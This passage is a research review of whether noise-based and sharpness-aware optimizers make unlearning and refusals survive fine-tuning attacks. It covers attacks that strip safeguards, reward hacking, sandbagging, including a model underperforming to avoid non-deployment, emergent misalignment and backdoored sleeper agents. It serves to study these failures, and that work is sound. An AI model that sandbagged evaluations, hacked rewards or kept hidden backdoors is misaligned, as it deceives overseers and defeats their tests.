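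The effect also depended on SAM's radius. On the Harry Potter task, verbatim recall after relearning was 67.5 without SAM, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. With the largest radius, retained knowledge fell by nearly a third, from 34.7 to 23.9. All of these radii are smaller than the distance an attack can move the weights. One step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move seven billion weights a distance of about 0.8, which is 80 times the radius of 0.01 that worked best. So the benefit must come from how SAM changes the loss landscape beyond the radius, rather than from any guarantee within it.

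### Other tests of the explanation

Later research has tested the explanations more than it has repeated the comparison between optimizers. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest challenge to the ranking. It tests unlearning with Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP, which use more of the gradient's structure than Adam because they treat each weight matrix as a whole. Choi and colleagues report that these optimizers reduce recovery under relearning attacks, whereas they should do worse if using less information made unlearning durable. Lang and colleagues had listed Muon and Shampoo among the optimizers they did not test.

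Small gains from SAM also appear outside language models. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) measured how much accuracy an image classifier regained after one pass of training on the images it had unlearned. For two unlearning methods, adding a form of SAM usually reduced this recovery by less than 2 points, and in one case recovery rose slightly. For a third method, recovery fell by 3 to 6 points.

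The attacker's optimizer also matters. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents an unlearning method designed to slow relearning by gradient descent. When the attack on an image generator used Adam instead, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones. *SAUL* (2026), which applies SAM to both the forget and retain losses, cautions that robustness to small weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

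### A different region, or different weights?

Lang and colleagues suggest that the zeroth-order method leads to a different basin than Adam does. They tested models along the straight line between the Adam solution and each of the other optimizers' solutions. Scores stayed stable on the way to the 1-bit Adam and signSGD solutions, but not on the way to the zeroth-order one.

This shows that the zeroth-order solution is different, but not that the difference makes it durable. 1-bit Adam resisted relearning better than Adam even though the two shared a basin, so durability doesn't require a separate basin. A separate basin may not be typical of perturbation-based training either, since ES and GRPO solutions were connected in experiments by Hoy and colleagues. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) found smooth paths between unlearned models for three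 of four methods on TOFU, including GradDiff and NPO, and suggests that unlearned solutions are best seen as points on one connected surface.

Unlearning might also be harder to reverse when it moves a model far from its original weights, because an attacker has further to go back. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 unlearned models that still worked. Greater distance went with less recovery, but the correlation was only −0.36, and it weakened to −0.10 without the models made by the paper's own pruning method. A measure of which weights had changed predicted recovery much better, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.74 respectively. This measure is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the unwanted material than for the retained material.

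A weight's gradient is proportional to the strength of the signal passing through it. If the fine-tuning data send no signal through a weight, training can't change that weight, and whatever unlearning did to it will last. The pruning method sets such weights to zero. On a one-billion-weight Llama model, an attack raised a score for recoverable text by 0.102 after pruning, compared with 0.205 after NPO, even though the attack used both unwanted and retained data. The two models had similar general performance before the attack.

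This account is unfavorable to ES and zeroth-order methods, which spread most of their movement across all the weights. But the measure Chen and colleagues used is too coarse to rank methods that change every weight, so some of these methods could still be more durable than others. Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke models by adding noise, and these models looked robust when judged by distance. A noisy optimizer can likewise make unlearning look robust if recovered knowledge is the only thing measured.

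### From removing knowledge to instilling a disposition

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge rather than change behavior, but in practice the two are hard to separate. A model that Fan and colleagues trained with SAM answered a biology question with the letter n repeated five times. It had learned to produce nonsense on the topic, and nobody has shown that the knowledge was gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites earlier research concluding that unlearning is about as fragile as safety fine-tuning because both mostly hide knowledge.

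If so, the benefit of smoothing may carry over to refusals, since SAM and random smoothing can be applied to any loss. Fan and colleagues' tests with adversarial prompts give one specific reason to expect this. Plain NPO had barely changed the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. Smoothing changed these too, and the models trained with SAM or random smoothing resisted the prompts. Safety training has the same weakness, since it often affects mainly the opening words of a reply. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applied SAM to something closer to a disposition, the tendency of image-processing models to describe things that aren't there.

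The zeroth-order result is less likely to carry over to aligned behavior. Random drift can help a model forget, because damage to the weights destroys knowledge. But it can't teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it may blur that distinction if the model has already learned it. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss this, because a model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers. The test would also have to check that the model still answers harmless requests before and after the attack.

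Undoing refusals is also a different task from reversing unlearning, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge. A method that doubles the number of examples needed to relearn biology might add only a few steps to an attack on refusals. Lang and colleagues list safety alignment among the areas they didn't test, and say further study is needed to determine whether simpler optimizers improve robustness in general.

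## Do perturbation-aware training methods protect refusals?

Lang and colleagues didn't test their optimizers on safety training, but other researchers have added perturbations to the training that teaches a model to refuse, then tried to undo the refusals by fine-tuning. Most of these methods use backpropagation and choose the perturbation deliberately, so they are closer to SAM than to ES.

Without these methods, fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and making models larger has not solved the problem. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples. Its harmfulness score reached 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The score also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, which may be why the larger model scored higher.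 In *RefusalGuard*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning with low-rank adapters.

### Perturbing hidden states

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, started from an observation about hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. Harmful fine-tuning shifted the hidden states that a safety-trained model produced for harmful requests, and the shift grew with the share of harmful data. They reasoned that refusals would last longer if the model learned to refuse despite such shifts. Each step of Vaccine works as follows:

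1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and use backpropagation to find the change in the hidden states that would raise the loss fastest.
2. Scale this change to a fixed length, ρ.
3. Run the model again with the change added, and compute the gradient for the weights.
4. Use that gradient to update the weights, then discard the change.

This is SAM applied to hidden states instead of weights. A later version, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), perturbs only selected layers to save memory.

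Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama 2 7B with and without Vaccine, then fine-tuned both versions on 1,000 examples of movie-review sentences labeled as positive or negative, with some examples replaced by harmful ones. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags as unsafe. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the score was 52.6 for the model with ordinary safety training and 42.8 for the one trained with Vaccine.

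Most of that gap existed without any harmful data, when the scores were 48.6 and 42.4. Making 5% of the data harmful raised the ordinary model's score by 4.0 points and Vaccine's by only 0.4, but making 20% harmful raised them by 11.4 and 14.2. Vaccine resisted the light attack well but did no better than ordinary training against the heavier one. Both models were also poor at refusing to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with strong refusals.

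Huang and colleagues also tried random Gaussian noise in place of the chosen perturbation. Of the perturbations tested in these studies, this was the most similar to those ES uses.

| Perturbation in safety training | Harmful score after attack | Accuracy on the review task |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, ρ = 2 | 49.0 | 93.6% |
| Chosen, ρ = 10 | 44.2 | 89.0% |
| Random, variance 0.001 | 56.4 | 93.8% |
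| Random, variance 0.01 | 53.6 | 69.6% |
| Random, variance 0.1 | 37.2 | 56.4% |
| Random, variance 1 | 16.6 | 46.6% |

Ordinary safety training gave a harmful score of 55.2 in this setting, so mild random noise didn't help. Stronger noise reduced harmful answers, but it also left the model unable to label movie reviews, a task with two possible labels where guessing would give about 50% accuracy. A model that can't do that probably can't give useful harmful advice either.

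This result is evidence against the idea that any perturbation during safety training will protect refusals. It isn't conclusive for ES, because the noise levels aren't comparable with the σ of 0.001 that ES uses, and because random smoothing slowed relearning somewhat in Fan and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

### Rehearsing a harmful step

The same team's next method perturbs the weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalize the model if that step would work well. Let f be the loss on safe answers and h the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimizes

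f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)],

where w is the list of weights, α is the length of the simulated step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part in square brackets is how much the harmful loss would fall. For example, if it would fall from 3.0 to 2.8 and λ is 5, the penalty is 1.0. Booster computes three gradients per update, one on safe answers and two on harmful answers (before and after the simulated step), so safety training takes about three times as long.

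For a short step, the drop in harmful loss is approximately α times the length of the loss gradient. Booster therefore reduces the slope of the harmful loss, while ES with a reward for refusing would penalize the curvature of the refusal reward. These can be very different, because a model's refusal rate can stay level over a wide region where the harmful loss is steep, and an attacker follows the harmful loss. *Antibody* similarly flattens the harmful loss so that harmful examples produce only weak gradients, while the safety loss keeps the harmful loss high.

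The Booster experiments are a fairer test than the earlier ones because every model had a harmful score below 2 after fine-tuning on clean data. The table shows the scores when 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
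| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster clearly helped, since the attack took 2,000 examples to bring the Booster model to the score that the ordinary model reached with 1,000. Vaccine's advantage had almost vanished by 2,500 examples. As with SAM in unlearning, both methods slowed the damage but did not stop it.

The benefit also depended on the customer's task. When Huang and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with general instructions instead of movie reviews, and trained for more passes through the data, Booster scored 36.7 and the ordinary model scored 40.7.

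Booster is sensitive to its settings too. Increasing λ from 20 to 100 raised the harmful score from 5.2 to 77.2, and increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised it from 8.3 to 72.4. Both higher scores are far worse than the ordinary model's 33.7. A perturbation needs the right size as well as the right direction, and a developer who doesn't test the model under attack might not notice that the size is wrong.

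### Training against simulated attackers

One simulated step is a crude model of an attack that lasts hundreds of steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate longer attacks. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has ordinary safeguards and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an attack from a training set of attacks, and fine-tune the current model with it for several steps.
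2. Measure a safety loss on the attacked model, and compute its gradient there.
3. Repeat this for other attacks, and average the gradients.
4. Add the gradient of a second loss that keeps the model's general abilities close to the original's.
5. Return to the weights from before the attacks, and update them with the combined gradient.

Step 5 takes the same shortcut as SAM by applying a gradient computed at the perturbed weights to the unperturbed ones. But TAR's perturbation is a whole fine-tuning run, which makes it the most realistic of any method here and the furthest from random noise.

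The safeguard's durability depended heavily on the choice of safety loss. In experiments on dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. That loss spiked during the attacker's first few steps but soon fell again. The model resisted throughout the simulated attack only when they rewarded it for being uncertain about its next word. A safeguard that looks strong in a short test can therefore fail if the test runs slightly longer.

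Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models against up to 26 attacks, varying the learning rate, optimizer and batch size, and reported that their safeguards could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

### Protecting refusals during later fine-tuning

Vaccine, Booster and TAR all change how a developer installs refusals. Other methods change the later fine-tuning, so they can help only if whoever runs it cooperates, as a company that fine-tunes models for its customers might. These methods aim to preserve existing refusals rather than install more durable ones.

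*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these methods. The method compares the gradients for safe and harmful answers to find the direction of weight change that would make the model more harmful. It then looks for a small change in the hidden states, called a probe, that makes moving in that direction less useful for the customer's task. It computes the task gradient with the probe in place and uses that gradient to update the weights. The probe is a chosen perturbation, like Vaccine's.

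Across three models with about seven billion weights each, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the average harmful score from 32.5 to 37.4, while fine-tuning with the probe lowered it to 23.1. The score fell below its starting point, so the method must add some safety as well as preserve what was there. When a quarter of the data was harmful, Llama 2 scored 47.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.1 with the probe. Wu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who fine-tuned the protected models on harmful data without the probe. The protected models' harmful scores rose, but less than those of unprotected models.

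The same study found that in many layers, the direction that improved performance on Alpaca had a cosine of more than 0.3 with the harmful direction, which may help explain why harmless data damages refusals. Two random directions in such a large space would have a cosine close to 0. Springer and colleagues assumed that harmless fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to the directions that control refusals and bends toward them later. For everyday instructions, at least, the overlap seems substantial, perhaps because both Alpaca and harmful data teach the model to answer instead of declining.

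Guo and colleagues took a simpler approach and used a variant of SAM for the harmless fine-tuning itself. When they fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, this greatly reduced the loss of refusals. With 5,000 examples, compliance with harmful requests was high with or without it.

### What happened when others tested the defenses

The Vaccine and Booster studies each simulated an attacker who used one fixed learning rate, which was a hundredth of the safety-training rate in Vaccine and a fiftieth in Booster. Real attackers can try many settings and keep the best result.

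Xiangyu Qi, who led the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, and colleagues re-tested defenses of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In the Booster study, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this work found attacks that defeat TAR and another defense, RepNoise, but they describe those attacks as corner cases. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) treats the problem as more serious, warning that a different prompt format or random seed can drastically change the outcome of an attack on a safeguarded model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and others, makes a related argument for testing models by modifying their weights or internal activations.

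Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They applied seven defenses, including Booster, Targeted Vaccine and TAR, to three models with about eight billion weights. They used the settings each defense's developers recommend, then tried 40 configurations of every attack.

- Booster left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
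- TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.
- Targeted Vaccine badly damaged the two Llama models. Their accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning, originally 38% to 46%, fell below 10%, yet their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

They also attacked the model that TAR's developers had released. Its worst score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, but its accuracy on the same test was only about 18%, compared with 45%. Some of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Damaged models also give less useful answers to harmful requests, so some of TAR's apparent protection may come from damage to the model.

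How well these defenses work depends heavily on the attack's length and share of harmful data. In a further experiment, Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster cut harmfulness after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning the version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22. When they attacked the same models at full strength, every harmfulness score was at least 0.82. The developers' positive results are probably real for the attacks they tried, but don't carry over to a determined attacker.

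Random variation can also be as large as the differences between methods. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two on Llama 2 7B. Before an attack with 500 harmful examples, all three models refused all ten test requests. Afterward, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model three and the combined model two. But when they trained and attacked the combined model again with identical settings, it refused four. Akram and colleagues describe the ranking as not statistically significant. They had no model with ordinary safety training for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped.

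*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that safeguards based on slowing an attacker's training face fundamental limits, and suggests cryptography or changes to the model's architecture as more promising directions. Those limits may apply to Booster, which tries to slow down training on harmful data, and to smoothing, which had a similar effect in unlearning.

### Filtering the data instead

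A developer can also make a model safer without changing the optimizer, by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* found this useful for models with public weights, though the protection can be broken.

A few dozen examples can remove refusals, but someone who attacks a model trained on filtered data has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. To offer comparable protection, an optimizer would have to make removing refusals about as hard as teaching the model a new subject. Booster falls far short of that, since it only doubled the number of examples needed in its developers' own tests. The best defenses have withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, but even that is a modest amount.

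Filtering also lets a developer make a stronger safety argument than a high refusal rate can support. If a model fails to produce dangerous information even after many different attacks on its weights, that is evidence that it lacks the ability, and the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason.

However, filtering isn't a substitute for refusals. It works only for topics that a developer can identify and remove, and a filtered model may still help with dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt. Filtering also can't teach a model to be honest or to pursue the intended objective, so the durability of those behaviors has to come from how the developer trains them.

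### A direct test of zeroth-order safety training

Only one study comes close to testing the conjecture that ES makes refusals more durable. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) refined refusals with zeroth-order optimization and then perturbed the models. They used it only at the end of training because, they argue, it is too slow and unstable to replace ordinary safety training.

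They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data with 100 steps of gradient descent, then 10 steps of the two-sided zeroth-order method with eight noise vectors per step. Afterward, they rounded the weights to four bits, rounded the activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) as well, or added random noise to either. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with before and after the zeroth-order steps. The first two columns use different judge models, and the last counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance.

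| Disturbance | HarmBench judge | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 → 6.7 | 5.7 → 5.7 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Four-bit weights | 9.0 → 6.7 | 8.3 → 5.7 | 13.7 → 8.3 |
| Four-bit weights and activations | 14.7 → 14.0 | 25.0 → 19.7 | 31.7 → 33.3 |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.7 → 10.7 | 14.7 → 14.7 |
| Weight noise, level 3 | 11.3 → 11.0 | 38.0 → 38.0 | 32.3 → 32.0 |
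| Activation noise, 10% | 21.1 → 19.7 | 26.0 → 25.1 | 26.4 → 24.9 |

Liu and colleagues saw the clearest gains when they rounded only the weights. They also compared the zeroth-order steps with 10 more steps of gradient descent. The zeroth-order steps led to lower average compliance under every disturbance, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

But the zeroth-order steps made almost no difference under random weight noise, the disturbance they are supposed to protect against. The model's ability to predict ordinary text under that noise hardly changed either. Ten steps seem to have moved the weights too little for the smoothed objective to have a noticeable effect. The gains under rounding might then be partly luck, because even a tiny change can make a weight near the boundary between two rounded values round to the other one. Adding random changes of the same size to the weights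 before rounding would test this. On a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the gains under the same kind of rounding were only 0.7 to 1.7 points.

A second version of the method perturbed only the four layers where disturbances did the most damage. It did better when both weights and activations had four bits, reducing compliance from 25.0% to 17.7% as measured by Llama Guard. Under weight noise at level 2, compliance fell from 12.0% to 10.7% as measured by the HarmBench judge. But it fell to the same figure when Liu and colleagues picked the layers by two unrelated criteria, so targeting fragile layers can't be the reason for that improvement.

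Liu and colleagues also prove that one zeroth-order step can narrow the gap between the smoothed loss and the ordinary loss. The proof assumes that gradient descent has already reached a point where the slope of the ordinary loss is zero. From there, a small enough step can reduce the smoothed loss while barely changing the ordinary loss. This is a sound reason to add the zeroth-order stage last, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. The same argument would apply to gradient descent on noisy weights.

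Most importantly, Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune the refined models. Their results concern the mildest kind of disturbance and don't show whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning on harmless data, let alone an attack. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that trains refusals with ES or any other zeroth-order method and then tries to remove them by fine-tuning.

A first test would be fairly easy to run. The ten zeroth-order steps took about two and a half minutes, after 19 minutes of gradient descent. The public toolkit from Hossain and colleagues can run their attacks on any model whose weights are available.

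## Do these optimizers make unwanted behavior last longer too?

If perturbing the weights makes trained behavior more durable, it should do the same for bad behavior. ES will settle on cheating as readily as on honest work if cheating earns a high reward across a wide region of weight space. Lehman and colleagues describe ES as robustness-seeking, but it selects for any behavior whose reward survives noise. So it matters a great deal whether good behavior tends to occupy wider regions than bad behavior.

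### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with a reward that ignored whether the answers were right. They wrote down the shortest correct answer to each question, and the penalty was the difference in character count between that answer and the model's. They trained on only two questions. One was 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. They tested on eight others, such as what the capital of France is.

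With this reward, "8" and "#" score equally well as answers to 3 + 5. Answering "#" would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend.

They ran ES and GRPO for 1,000 rounds, four times at each setting. Some GRPO runs penalized the model, with strength β, for moving its outputs away from the original model's. ES had no such penalty. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, where 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

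| Method | Reward | KL divergence from original | Reward hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

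ES earned similar or higher rewards while changing the model's outputs less, and its results varied much less between runs. Some GRPO models produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty weight β was 0 or 0.01. Qiu and colleagues left those models out of the averages, which may be why GRPO appears to diverge less without a penalty than with one.

They report that GRPO sometimes hacked the reward and ES never did, but not how often GRPO did. *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, the LessWrong post about the paper, mentions a couple of cases under ES too, though far fewer than under GRPO. Even if ES had none, its 12 runs (four at each of three noise levels) would be weak evidence that it rarely hacks. If a fifth of all ES runs ended in hacking, 12 runs would still all be clean about 7% of the time.

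### Why ES may have avoided the hack

Qiu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the weights near a hacked solution usually score poorly, so the solution does badly when ES averages over them. The other is that GRPO samples each token at random, so it can happen to produce a meaningless symbol, reward it and make it more likely. ES scores only the model's most likely answer, so the symbol won't appear until some noisy copy of the model gives it a higher probability than every alternative. This second explanation doesn't depend on the width of a basin. The experiment can't separate the two, but running GRPO on noisy weights would help, because it would smooth the objective while still sampling tokens.

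ES may also have stopped before the hack became useful. At a reward of 0.919, answers to the test questions were still about 160 characters off on average. A model that answered all eight with the same single symbol would be off by about two characters and score 0.999, higher than any average in the table. On the two training questions, though, correct short answers already earn the maximum reward, so nonsense could not have scored higher.

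Qiu and colleagues measured the low KL divergence only on the eight test questions, so it doesn't rule out larger changes on other prompts. By the random-walk formula, 1,000 rounds at these settings add a drift of about 0.003 to 0.004 per weight. Other studies found that models forgot earlier abilities at drifts of that size.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, and that ES may make it easier to train ethical behavior. The conciseness experiment only weakly supports either claim, because it tested one model on one reward and didn't measure refusals.

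### Are reward hacks brittle?

The LessWrong post concludes more generally that optimizing over a distribution of weights leads to more conservative solutions. It compares this to a proposal for keeping AI systems cautious by rewarding them for preserving their ability to achieve many other goals. The commenter who expected ES to find wider basins reasoned that its noisy copies may never land on a narrow hack.

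The same commenter then raised a problem with this argument. Suppose one copy in 1,000 happens to hack the reward and earns 100, while the rest earn 1. ES will move toward that copy more than toward any other, so later copies may find the hack more often.

The arithmetic partly supports this worry. The hacking copy would have a z-score of about 32, and every other copy about −0.03. With a step size of σ/2, one round would move the weights about 1.6% of the way to the hacking copy. That would make the hack noticeably easier to find if it depended on a few directions in weight space, but hardly at all if it required a precise setting of billions of weights. Ranking the rewards, as Salimans and colleagues did, would make the move toward the hacking copy smaller.

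A narrow hack can also raise the smoothed objective more than an honest improvement does, if the hack's reward is high enough. The hack in this example raises the average reward by 0.099, while an honest improvement that adds 0.1 to the reward of half the copies raises it by only 0.05. A reward with a low maximum, such as the share of tests passed, limits how much a hack can gain.

The skeptic in the exchange doubted that hacks are brittle, because "reward hacking" is a human category. A reward function doesn't distinguish hacks from intended solutions, so there is no obvious reason for all hacks to share a geometric property such as sensitivity to noise. The skeptic also thought that evolutionary methods hack rewards about as much as reinforcement learning does.

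Honest work may sometimes be more easily disrupted by noise than hacking is. In experiments by Dailey and colleagues, the same noise did more damage to a model's Sudoku score as the model got better at the puzzles. Solving a puzzle takes a chain of precise steps, and noise can break any of them. A hack such as printing the same symbol for every question takes no precision, so it could easily survive more noise. Dailey and colleagues didn't study hacking, so this comparison is an inference.

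### How to settle the question

The skeptic suggested measuring how the reward changes with the amount of noise around hacked solutions, and comparing this with other solutions. A careful version of the test would go as follows:

1. Train many models on a reward that they can hack, using one method throughout, and sort them into hacked and honest ones.
2. Pair hacked models with honest ones that earn the same reward.
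3. Add random noise to each model at several values of σ, with many copies at each, and plot the average reward.
4. Check what the noisy copies actually do, since a hacked model that loses reward might become honest or might just break.

If noise lowers the reward of hacked models faster than that of honest ones, smoothing discourages hacking. If both fall at about the same rate, smoothing is neutral, and if the reward of honest models falls faster, smoothing encourages hacking. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.90 without noise and 0.85 with it. A hack that earns 1.00 without noise would earn less than the honest solution under ES only if noise cut its reward below 0.85. The result could differ between kinds of hacks, so testing with a single reward wouldn't be enough.

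### Adding noise to models that underperform on purpose

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, ran a similar test on a different unwanted behavior, sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. They added Gaussian noise to models' weights, raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this five times. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it.

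This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that weren't sandbagging and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were. Most of the sandbagging models had been prompted to do badly, but two had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Their ratios were 5.0 on math problems and 3.1 on questions about dangerous knowledge. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, wasn't instructed to underperform, but it was given a note saying that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well at math. Adding noise raised its score by about half. When the note instead said they wouldn't deploy it if it did badly, the gain was less than a tenth.

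So noise can disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability, which supports the view that some unwanted behavior is brittle. The noise level that worked best was close to what ES uses for at least two of the prompted models (σ of 0.0004 and 0.0012), but it was higher for one of the password-protected models (0.0052).

However, Tice and colleagues reported the best of about 500 noisy copies, whereas ES optimizes the average performance across copies. Finding one good copy helps detect sandbagging, but it doesn't show that the typical copy stops sandbagging. Random guessing could also explain some of the gains. The model with a ratio of 10.3 must have answered fewer than 10% of multiple-choice questions correctly without noise, so noise that made it guess would have raised its score. Guessing can't explain the gains on math problems with open answers. Most of the sandbagging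 also came from a prompt, and noise may disrupt a model's response to an unusual instruction more easily than a trained habit.

### Broad misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one subject can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also praise dictators. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) examines why fine-tuning has this broad effect instead of making the model harmful only in the subject it was trained on.

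They trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They also tried to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't achieve this. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data, and when they added enough good advice to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded only by penalizing KL divergence from the original model on other subjects. With that penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

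They made three pairs of broad and narrow models, each pair with a different kind of small adapter on one layer, and compared them in three ways.

- **Efficiency.** The broad adapters reached a lower loss on the medical data, usually with smaller weights.
- **Noise.** They replaced each adapter x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 80% of the original adapter plus 60% of the noise. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow adapters rose more.
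- **Further training.** When they removed the KL penalty and kept training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

In a comment on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the broad solution has a lower loss because a narrow model has to recognize that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and occasional failures raise the loss sharply. Suppose the narrow model gives the target answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions but 0.01 on the 5% it fails to recognize as medical. Its average loss is 0.33. A broad model that always gives the target answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, although its average probability is lower. Another commenter wasn't convinced, because language models are very good at telling when a question is medical. A third found the result unsurprising, since in their experience it takes less data to change a model's personality than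 to teach it a behavior that depends on a condition.

Consistent with the efficiency finding, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that none of the 29 learning-rate schedules it tested on one model and one dataset produced better broad alignment without a higher training loss.

### What a smoothing optimizer might do

If noise degrades narrow misalignment more than broad misalignment, narrow misalignment should also score worse on a smoothed objective. Training with ES, SAM or gradient descent on noisy weights should then be at least as likely as ordinary training to produce broad misalignment. A developer who used one of these methods on data with a hidden flaw, such as a batch of bad medical advice, might get a model that is more broadly misaligned and harder to correct. This is an inference from the noise test, since Turner and colleagues didn't train with any of these optimizers.

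The inference has two weak points. The experiment scaled the noise to the size of each adapter, so the narrow adapters, which tended to be larger, probably received more of it. The gap could shrink or disappear under ES, which adds noise with the same σ to every weight. The experiment also perturbed only one layer's adapter, while ES perturbs the whole model.

The same reasoning applies to refusals, because a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones is also following a condition. If conditional behavior is less stable under noise, a smoothing optimizer may weaken this distinction, so that the model refuses too much or too little. The optimizer could then make a habit of refusing almost everything very durable. On the other hand, a broad disposition to be helpful and honest might be as stable as broad misalignment. Turner and colleagues' experiment doesn't test either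 possibility.

### A backdoor that depended on the optimizer

A backdoor is an extreme case of conditional behavior, because it appears only when a trigger is present in the prompt. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, researchers at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models, and standard safety training didn't remove them. Several later attempts to build equally durable backdoors failed.

In 2026, another team replicated the study with two Llama models. Their harmless backdoor made the models repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering when the trigger was present, and at first it worked every time. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models without the trigger. They tried ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers, and also fine-tuning on the same kind of prompts with answers written in the style of a pirate.

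They also varied how they installed the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad text. This method is labeled "distilled reasoning" in the table.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
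| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | Still present | Gone |
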